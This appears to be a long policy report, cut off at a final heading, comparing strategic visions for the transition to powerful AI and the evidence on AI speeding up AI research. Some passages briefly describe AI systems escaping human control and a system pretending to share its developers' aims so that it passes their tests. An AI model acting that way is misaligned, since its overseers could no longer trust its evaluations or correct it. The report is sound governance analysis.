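# Strategic visions for powerful AI and the policies they favour

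## What is a strategic vision for AI, and what is it meant to prevent?

A strategic vision for AI is a high-level view of how the world could safely make the transition to powerful AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Researchers in AI governance (the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should steer the technology) use the idea to explain why people who fear the same disasters recommend opposite policies. Some want the United States and its allies to get powerful AI first. Others hope for a balance between rivals, joint development, a worldwide halt, or control spread among many actors.

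Export controls on AI chips are an example. The US government bars the chip designer Nvidia from selling its most advanced products to China, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists four bills that would tighten the controls. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he wrote in January that China will build its own chip industry in any case, but that this will take many years and American chips would give it "a big boost" in the meantime. Anthropic expects AI will soon let a government repress its citizens on an unprecedented scale, so it wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

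alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, is at least as worried. In *alesziegler's Quick takes*, the writer argues that if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every cognitive task) may be close, AI development should be paused internationally at once. alesziegler thinks that competition between the United States and China is probably the biggest obstacle to a pause, and that Washington should therefore ease its chip controls, which sour relations between the two countries.

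Amodei's good outcome depends on one side keeping its lead, while alesziegler's depends on both sides stopping together. The controls that help preserve a lead may wreck the chance of a joint stop. But someone who wants a pause could still favour the controls because they think China will only agree to stop if it is losing.

### Some technical background

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Developers train them by running a program that uses huge amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model performs well. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that more compute is attractive because many leaders of frontier companies believe in scaling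 laws, under which performance improves at predictable rates as developers add computing power, data and model size.

Chips are physical goods, so a government can try to count them, track them or stop them at a border. A model's weights are a file, which a thief can copy for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. A developer can also choose to publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter and that nobody can take back afterwards.

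AI systems can also help with AI research by writing code and running experiments. If they come to do most of that work, each generation of models could speed up development of the next. A lead of a few months might then grow into a very large one, and governments might have little time to negotiate. The strength of this effect is disputed.

### Theories of victory

A theory of victory, a term from military strategy, is related to a strategic vision but stricter. The strategist Eliot Cohen included it in his model of strategy, alongside elements such as ends, means and sequencing. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Kevin Benson, a retired US Army colonel, recalls asking Cohen in 2012 what he meant by the term. Cohen's answer was "why do we think this will work?" Benson uses the example of American support for Ukraine, where the policy was to supply arms and the objectives included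 a sovereign Ukraine and a stable Europe. A theory of victory connects the policy to the objectives by completing the sentence "we will be victorious because".

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis urged people in AI governance to state their theories of victory openly. Some of them already used the phrase, which the group defined as an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is a state of existential security, in which the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future with care. An acceptable endgame must also keep options open, so a secure but miserable world that nobody can change would not qualify.

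The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily at once. It must also specify what people should do, so hoping that the technology hits an unforeseen barrier is not a strategy, even if one appears. Because the future is uncertain, a good theory may be conditional, with one endgame and strategy if AI advances quickly and another if it advances slowly.

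Convergence Analysis argues that the risk must be "negligible" because any larger risk, given enough time, makes catastrophe almost certain. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving one century is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving five is less than 1 per cent. The argument assumes that the yearly risk stays above some floor. If it instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, the total risk over all time is less than 20 per cent, which is still terrible but far from certain.

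The group's threshold for "negligible" risk is an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the risk is constant, an expected time of 500 years means a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and roughly an 18 per cent chance within the first century, which few people would call negligible.

Even so, the standard is strict enough to exclude some popular ideas. Convergence Analysis holds that mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return, does not provide existential security, because it works only as long as the nuclear powers behave rationally. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and someone who considers that record good enough will be more open to deterrence between AI powers. Strategic visions in the broad sense can include such arrangements, because they need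 only describe a way through the transition and can leave open what keeps the world safe for centuries after it.

"Victory" here means victory over the danger. In Washington, the word often means victory over China. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, uses it that way in its *Blueprint for Strategic Victory*, which aims for American leadership and a competitive edge. One could believe that victory over China is the way to achieve victory over the danger, but that claim needs its own argument.

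A vision is also different from a forecast, which is a prediction of what will probably happen. For example, Segal reports a forecast that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years of his writing if the scaling laws hold. Two people can accept this forecast and draw opposite conclusions about what to do. A scenario is one possible combination of "strategic parameters", regardless of how likely it is. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses this term for the uncertain features of the world that matter for AI governance, such as how soon powerful AI comes and how hard it is to make safe.

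A policy is a single measure, and analysts can test policies without settling on a vision. CFG's *AI Preparedness* does this for Europe, with twenty policy options that perform well in all five of its scenarios. But analysts still need a standard for judging performance. CFG uses Europe's strategic position, and someone who wanted a worldwide halt would rate the same options differently.

### Three dangers

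The fullest comparison of visions so far is *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine visions and rate each for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers.

Loss of control is the outcome in which AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. Nuclear weapons have no aims, and Convergence Analysis points out that they carry no such risk. A country building superintelligence, however, could bring disaster on itself with no enemy involved. If that is likely enough, building superintelligence is a mistake even for a country certain to come first.

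War between great powers is a danger because a state has a reason to act first if it expects a rival to dominate it soon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and they propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation. It can be hard to tell whether a policy makes war more or less likely. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* describes how chip controls could do either. Cutting economic ties leaves both sides with less to lose from a conflict, but if the moment when one power overtakes another is especially dangerous, postponing it may help keep the peace. Its author does not claim to know which effect is larger.

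Concentration of power means that a small group ends up making the important decisions in a company, a government or the whole world. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours how this could happen without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue, and people grow richer and vote for whoever offers them the most. But a handful of oligarchs secretly decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes. Rulers and owners have always needed many people to work for them, and those people could refuse. The underlying worry is that AI workers might remove that check.

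Other lists also include misuse, such as terrorists using AI to help make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors give this risk a good deal of weight. It matters most for visions that would give many people access to powerful models.

A policy that reduces one danger can increase another. A worldwide halt to AI development would do a lot to prevent loss of control, but someone would have to enforce it. In an essay that Convergence Analysis quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that governments should therefore be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the ban. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, enforcing the halt would raise the risk of war.

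War between rivals becomes impossible if one party can overrule all the others. Bertrand Russell saw this soon after Hiroshima and proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to force other countries to disarm or join an American-led alliance. He thought one or two short wars would be enough. Convergence Analysis calls the AI version an "AI Leviathan", a single AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that enforces the rules on everyone. It might well keep the peace, but it would also be the greatest concentration of power in history, and if its makers got something wrong, nobody might be able to change it.

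Publishing the weights of the best models is meant to prevent concentration, since no company or government would have them to itself, but it makes loss of control more likely. Anybody can then remove the safeguards or train the models further. If such a model turns out to be hard to control, nobody can withdraw it, and a later agreement to halt would have to cover every copy.

No vision removes all three dangers at no cost, then, and a person's choice depends partly on which danger looks largest.

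### From cruxes to policy

Delaney and colleagues describe how views on cruxes help determine which vision a person prefers, and how that vision informs policy objectives. Cruxes are factual uncertainties whose resolution would change that preference, such as the pace of AI progress and how far AI will transform relations between states. Some objectives hardly depend on the vision. Nearly all of the nine, for example, favour better cybersecurity at AI companies. The value of a larger American lead over China does depend on the vision, because such a lead is worth less to anyone who wants to preserve a balance of power.

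The choice between visions depends partly on how quickly a rival can copy a breakthrough. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman write that people who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to replicate, while those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. If copying is slow, a lead is worth having, so trying to win the race is more appealing and chip controls look like a sensible way to do it. If copying is fast, the case for racing is weaker. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks that the race is already a dead heat and that Chinese firms get round the controls by renting data centres abroad. He concludes that the United States should work with Beijing on safety, according to a summary of his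 article in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026).

The links in this chain are looser than they look in the diagram. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas, a governance researcher with a background in international law, sorted the field into fifteen perspectives, each with its own assumptions and theory of victory. A reader objected to a table that placed the perspectives by how optimistic they were about technology and about governance. The reader wrote that you can infer a lot about someone's assumptions from their perspective, but that the same assumptions are compatible with many perspectives. Values also matter, so two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about strategy if one would risk a war to prevent a permanent dictatorship and the other would not.

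A more serious problem is that people may reason backwards, choosing the policy first and then finding a vision to justify it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling chips to China will make it depend on American technology, whereas a ban will lead Chinese firms to learn to do without it. The argument has the right structure and may be correct, but it is also what one would expect from a company that, by Huang's own figure, had been shut out of a $50 billion market. Then, in the week that Congress was due to question Huang, Nvidia signalled that it was open to supporting limits on such exports. Political pressure seems a more likely cause than a sudden change of view about what Chinese engineers can do. Amodei has interests too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies that want those chips.

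People's backgrounds can bias their reasoning, just as money can. Maas says his probably biases him towards regulation and international cooperation, and against plans in which one actor proceeds alone. The evidence does little to correct such biases, because it leaves room for so many futures that people can easily believe in the one that suits the policy they already like. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders for a paper on international security, and concluded that AI's future is still unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible, visions".

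As a partial remedy, another of Maas's readers suggested writing down what evidence should change your mind about each perspective. This is quite doable for chip controls. Huang could say how fast Chinese chip output would have to grow, despite continued American sales, before he gave up the idea that those sales keep China dependent on American chips. Amodei could say how fast it would have to grow under a ban before he concluded that the ban had failed. Someone who cannot name any such figure probably chose the policy before the perspective.

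## Which visions have been proposed, and how do they differ?

Lists of strategic visions vary in length. Maas lists fifteen perspectives, Delaney and colleagues list nine visions, and a comparison of governance strategies published in December 2024 has only three. The lengths differ partly because some authors divide the field more finely than others. The lists also contain different kinds of things, including strategies, which are plans that somebody wants to carry out, and scenarios, which can be futures that nobody wants.

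Two of the main lists consist of scenarios. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the danger of losing control of AI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios, several of which are disasters. It is a report for RAND, an American research organisation.

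### Five families and a default

Most visions belong to one of five families, which differ in what they rely on for safety. This report's grouping does not exactly match any author's.

In the first family, winning the race, one state or coalition gets powerful AI before anyone else and uses its lead to set the terms. Barnett and Scher's version is a US National Project, in which the American government helps AI companies with security, restricts exports, and then takes over much of the development to reach superintelligence first. If the superintelligence does what its makers intend, which Barnett and Scher think would take a miracle, the United States could use it to shut down competing projects and perhaps force other countries to accept an American-led order. They base this version on the writings of Amodei and of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Parikh's *Five plans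 for navigating the intelligence explosion* describes a similar plan called "dominance", in which a private American company, rather than a government project, may make the breakthrough.

Under mutual deterrence, rivals don't bid for dominance because others threaten to disrupt any attempt. The proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors is the best-known example. It closely resembles Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage", which they describe as a halt that countries bring about through threats. Deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it in time.

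In joint development, states build powerful AI together or under common rules. Parikh treats these as two separate plans. In one, several powers pool their money and compute in a single project, as European countries do at the physics laboratory CERN. In the other, countries keep their own projects, but an international body inspects them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

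A halt is an internationally enforced stop to the development of more powerful AI until it is judged safe to resume. Barnett and Scher favour this and think it might have to last for decades. They accept that there is too little political will for it today, so they mainly ask for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if the world decides to. They argue that people who don't worry about loss of control should want this too, because the same means would help against terrorism. The report *A Narrow Path* instead calls for a twenty-year moratorium, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposes a treaty that would take effect only when AI reaches specific dangerous capabilities.

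The last family is distributed control, in which many actors hold powerful AI and check one another. Its supporters usually want to develop protective technology faster than dangerous technology, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls defensive acceleration. In Parikh's version, "immunization", AI systems watch for cyberattacks and new pathogens, and several layers of defence contain the damage when somebody misuses AI.

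The default is lightly regulated private development, which is roughly what the United States has had so far. Barnett and Scher call it "Light-Touch" and have not seen a credible account of how it could last. They expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies.

| Vision | Who builds powerful AI | Number of projects | How rival states relate | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
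| Winning the race | One government, or companies close to it | One, or a few within one bloc | The leader tries to keep the others behind | The leader sets the rules for everyone |
| Mutual deterrence | Governments or companies in rival states | At least two | Each watches the others and threatens sabotage | A stand-off, which may turn into a formal agreement |
| Joint development | An international body, or states under common rules | One shared project, or several under inspection | They are partners, or accept inspection | States share the control and the benefits |
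| Halt | Nobody, above an agreed level of capability | None at the frontier | Each checks that the others have stopped | Development resumes when it is safe, in a way still to be settled |
| Distributed control | Many companies and governments | Many | They compete, but none can dominate | Defences keep up with attacks |
| Default: light regulation | Private companies | Several | They compete with few agreed limits | None planned |

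The columns roughly match the dimensions on which Delaney and colleagues' nine visions vary: the type and extent of government involvement, the centralisation of development, and the geopolitical dynamics. Ownership and centralisation are separate questions, because a government could sponsor several competing projects and a single company could end up with the only project that matters.

Real proposals don't always fit in one row. Cooperative Development, a strategy in the December 2024 comparison, is mostly distributed control, though its name suggests joint development. Under it, national and international regulation gives careful developers a head start, which they use to build defences before dangerous systems spread. Its supporters expect them to spread eventually and don't want any one project to dominate. Visions can also follow one another or be combined. Parikh suggests that a halt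 could be a temporary bridge to an inspection regime, or that a group of allies could build AI jointly to stay ahead of everyone else.

### How dangerous is each one?

Barnett and Scher rate their four scenarios on the risks of loss of control, misuse, war and "bad lock-in". Bad lock-in means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
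|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt is rated at least as good as every alternative on every risk, so anyone who accepts these ratings and can have a halt should choose it. The choice is harder for someone who thinks a halt is infeasible. Replacing light regulation with a national project reduces misuse, because fewer people get access to powerful models, but it makes war and lock-in more likely, and the risk of losing control stays high. The threat of sabotage looks better than the national project on two risks and no worse on the others. That presumably assumes the stand-off holds, and Barnett and Scher list "ambiguous stability" among the drawbacks of this approach.

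These ratings describe what each scenario would be like if it came about, but leave out the chance of getting there, which is the main problem for a halt. Barnett and Scher do say, in a separate list of pros and cons, that a halt is difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. Delaney and colleagues rate feasibility separately, which makes it harder for an attractive but unlikely vision to rank highest.

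An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent if nobody attempts a halt and 10 per cent if a halt succeeds. Suppose also that only one attempt in five succeeds, and that a failed attempt raises the risk to 60 per cent because the most careful developers slow down while others carry on. The risk of trying is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 per cent, the same as not trying. The December 2024 comparison suggests that a failed moratorium may be much worse than no attempt at all.

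All the ratings are judgements. Delaney and colleagues call theirs "subjective", and Barnett and Scher say theirs are their own analysis, based mainly on the general descriptions of the scenarios. Barnett and Scher also warn that they may have misrepresented other people's plans, because earlier accounts of those plans are often vague.

Barnett and Scher's premises explain much of the first column. They consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think that learning to prevent it may take decades, so any scenario in which someone develops AI at full speed gets a high rating. Someone who expects present safety methods to be good enough would lower the ratings for the national project and for light regulation. For that person, the remaining objection to a national project would be that it could cause a war or a dictatorship. That person would also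 give more weight to another drawback that Barnett and Scher list for a halt, that it would delay the benefits of AI.

### How the choice depends on timelines and difficulty

The December 2024 comparison, which Barnett and Scher cite as one of the two earlier works most similar to theirs, leaves those premises open. Besides Cooperative Development, it covers a Global Moratorium, which is a halt, and Strategic Advantage, a form of winning the race in which the United States or a group of allies nationalises its AI companies, formally or in practice. It examines how the best choice among the three depends on two uncertain facts.

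The two factors are the timeline and the difficulty of alignment. The timeline is how long it will take until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Alignment here means making AI systems reliable enough in their aims that people can trust them to protect against misused or uncontrolled AI. Its difficulty is rated from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training techniques are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as inspecting a model's internal workings for signs of deception. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or has no solution.

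| Alignment difficulty | Extremely short timeline (about three years) | Short (under 5 years) | Medium (5 to 20 years) | Long (over 20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Leans towards Global Moratorium | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Leans towards Global Moratorium | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | A stricter Cooperative Development, or Strategic Advantage around levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
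| Hard (8–10) | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, most clearly under 10 years | Cooperative Development |

If powerful AI is more than twenty years away (the right-hand column), there is time to improve the science and build institutions, so the authors prefer Cooperative Development even if alignment is hard. A moratorium declared now would use up political capital long before the critical period. Starting a race would also be a mistake, because it would speed up AI and worsen relations with rivals without securing a lead that lasts until it matters.

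In the paper's view, if alignment is easy but AI arrives within five years, there is more reason to worry that people will use it to cause harm before society has adapted, and there is little time to negotiate with rivals. Both points favour one well-defended project that keeps dangerous capabilities to itself. If alignment is hard, being first does not help. The paper calls this competition a "suicide race", and the sensible response is to stop it.

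They say the middle row needs the most further work. At moderate difficulty, an AI system might pretend to share its developers' aims in order to pass their tests, so ordinary product regulation may not catch the problem. With a national project, the government could spend as much as it liked on alignment research instead of trying to impose high standards on several competing companies. This is why the case for nationalisation extends to medium timelines around levels 5 and 6. However, the project would be under pressure to cut corners if it thought a rival was catching up.

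The grid's left-hand column favours the slowest strategy to set up, a moratorium, when there is least time. Governments that distrust each other would have to agree to it and find a way to check compliance. To deal with this, the paper suggests agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a moratorium, such as AI becoming able to replace human researchers. Its example of an extremely short timeline was AI arriving in 2027, which is now next year. People who still expect powerful AI by then would already have needed such an agreement.

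The grid also assumes that readers start out roughly indifferent between the three strategies, which the authors admit is unrealistic. It shows only the direction in which a fact should shift a reader's view. Someone who rejects Strategic Advantage because it could start a war should object to it somewhat less if alignment is easy and time is short, but might still reject it. All three strategies are treated as possible in principle, although the authors consider Cooperative Development the easiest to get adopted and a moratorium the hardest.

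They also consider how easily a country could change course, which the grid cannot show. A country pursuing Cooperative Development can later tighten its rules into a moratorium or join a race, but one that has started an arms race will find it hard to persuade anyone that it now wants to cooperate. Leaving a moratorium is also risky, because if chips have kept improving, AI could advance very fast once the ban ends. They conclude that people who are unsure which part of the grid they are in should generally start with Cooperative Development.

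Barnett and Scher's preference for a halt fits the grid quite well. They think alignment is very hard and that superintelligence may arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, which puts them mostly in the part of the grid where the December 2024 paper also favours a moratorium. But the two works differ on defensive acceleration. The December 2024 paper makes it the core of the strategy it describes as least risky in itself. Barnett and Scher treat it as a possible improvement to Light-Touch and are pessimistic about it, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

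Even if alignment is easy, people could still misuse an obedient AI system. The December 2024 paper discusses whether attack will be easier than defence, but it assumes that easier attack generally goes together with hard alignment, so its grid has no separate axis for it. The grid therefore omits a world in which alignment is easy and biological weapons are also easy to make. Elsewhere the paper says that an advantage for attackers strengthens the case for Strategic Advantage, or for a moratorium if attackers look likely to keep their advantage.

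### The same vision can end well or badly

Pavel and colleagues describe eight scenarios for how things could turn out, which are useful for asking where a vision might lead. They sort the scenarios by whether one actor leads or several race closely, and by who gains power as a result. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

| | Favours the United States | Favours its adversaries | Weakens both | Development halts |
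|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

An American attempt to win the AI race could lead to "The New '90s", a scenario in which the government works closely with companies, China is more than a year behind, and Washington decides who gets access to the technology. It could also lead to "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which China fears falling behind permanently and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. The paper compares this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

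Control by many actors also has a good and a bad version. In the scenario led by a coalition of democracies, attack and defence stay in balance, and the United States and its allies keep the best chips from their adversaries. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, export controls fail, and criminals and political radicals get systems as good as those of governments. The scenarios differ largely because of facts about the technology that no government can choose.

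The two axes influence each other. If training becomes cheap, for example, no single country can easily dominate. The sorting is a little rough in places. The AGI Coup, in which AI systems escape human control, is in the row for a single leading actor, but its description has several companies racing and deploying their systems too hastily.

Both halts turn out badly. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, conflict stops development. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident leads to a treaty, but inspections are patchy, and the United States and China both keep developing powerful AI in breach of it. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, rate the risk of war under a halt as low. They describe a halt that countries collectively enforce and, ideally, can verify, while Pavel and colleagues assume that the treaty doesn't change the rivalry between the two powers. So the disagreement is about how states would behave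 under a treaty, which more research on AI itself won't settle.

Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for their impact, not as predictions, and revised them after interviewing 26 people, mainly AI experts, who had commented on an earlier, shorter set. Many interviewees doubted that international governance would work, which may be one reason the treaty in The Corked Bottle does so badly. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that any blind spots among the interviewees could have carried over into the scenarios.

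Pavel and colleagues' premises also shape how they classify Cold War 2, a scenario in which the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI and neither can dominate the other. They count it as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses the clear advantage it had before. A supporter of mutual deterrence might consider rough equality a reasonable basis for peace, although the scenario is tense and could easily turn into a war. Barnett and Scher would ask whether anyone could control the systems the two sides had built.

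### Views that the lists leave out

One recent proposal doesn't belong to any of the five families. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whichever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. They want the country to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, so that future leaders have as many options as possible. The strategy could suit people who can't decide between the families, since it doesn't depend on knowing who will build powerful AI first, but it leaves open what future leaders should do with their options.

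The lists start from the prospect of extremely powerful AI, so they leave out other views. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos and similar texts from three camps, and only the people who fear an existential catastrophe share most of the lists' concerns. Accelerationists see AI as a transformative force that society should unleash, and would probably prefer that governments leave the default in place. Critical AI scholars emphasise the harm AI does today and trace it to existing inequality. None of the five families deals with that directly, and even a complete halt at the frontier could leave the AI systems they object to in use.

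## Could one actor gain a decisive advantage through AI?

Winning the AI race is worth most if the winner can dictate terms to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called that position a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has it when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

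The definition concerns what an actor could do, so an actor might have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it. Whether an actor has the advantage also depends on how strong everyone else is. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

A large lead in AI is weaker than a decisive advantage, because it only means that a follower needs a long time to catch up. The lead becomes decisive if the leader can use that time to do something the follower can't undo. Military superiority isn't enough either. According to Pruet and colleagues, the United States spent about $78 billion on defence research in 2016, over seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD (mostly rich countries) put together, but it still couldn't have disarmed Russia. Nor does the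 power to destroy a country amount to domination, since Russia could destroy the United States but couldn't rule it.

The argument that AI could give one actor a decisive advantage has four steps. First, AI speeds up AI research. Second, the leading developer therefore extends its lead. Third, that developer or its government uses the more capable AI to gain military, economic or political power. Fourth, rivals can't stop this in time. Someone could find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion, because if each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 24 per cent. The argument also assumes that the leader controls its AI, since otherwise the AI system itself would have the advantage.

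### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, where collaborating means doing large chunks under close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

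That is a startling increase for six months, but Anthropic used its own AI to measure it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages. Claude then investigated how people and AI did them, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The index also measures the share of work done by AI, which is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 35 per cent faster.

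A more direct measure is how fast the models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Taken literally, this means improvement would have sped up by about a fifth without AI's help.

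The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. METR also says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up.

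Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical and safety report released with the model in September. In the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times. METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

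AI assistance with research probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better training method can produce a burst of progress even if people do all the research. METR, too, thinks that factors other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

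Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the employees are right about their own tasks, the company as a whole can speed up much less, because some parts of the research still take as long as before.

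### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

A one-off doubling is far too small to give one actor a decisive advantage. For the leader to pull far ahead, each improvement in AI would have to bring the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this would happen. Its measure of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach a given capability. More capable models help to find better algorithms, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, which slows progress.

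They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. In their baseline model this happens when

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

Here *C* is AI capability and *Ȧ* is how much *A* improves in a given period. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. The first term measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. The product measures the loop in which better algorithms produce better AI, which then finds better algorithms.

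Suppose the left-hand side equals 0.8. When *A* doubles, improvements arrive 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast. But *A* is also twice as big, so its percentage growth rate falls by 13 per cent, and progress gradually slows. If the left-hand side equals 1.2, the growth rate rises by 15 per cent with every doubling, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that this would require a one-point rise in the index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. AI research therefore seems to be below the threshold, but they think the figure has been rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold in the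 near future.

This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can double the speed of research without causing it to keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. It shows that progress can be rapid even if the feedback is too weak to amplify itself. The feedback can also pass the threshold for amplifying itself before anyone notices an acceleration. The headline speed of progress is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the threshold is near.

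Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. If a training run has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them, the total compute needed can't fall by more than half, however efficient that part becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Research also needs compute for experiments, which took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to one estimate they cite. Research still needs human judgement too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much worse at choosing what to aim for.

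It is unclear whether these bottlenecks will matter soon. In a METR (2026) research note, two of the economics paper's authors wrote that the evidence for any of them isn't overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but METR isn't confident about that because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

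### Why faster research may not widen the gap

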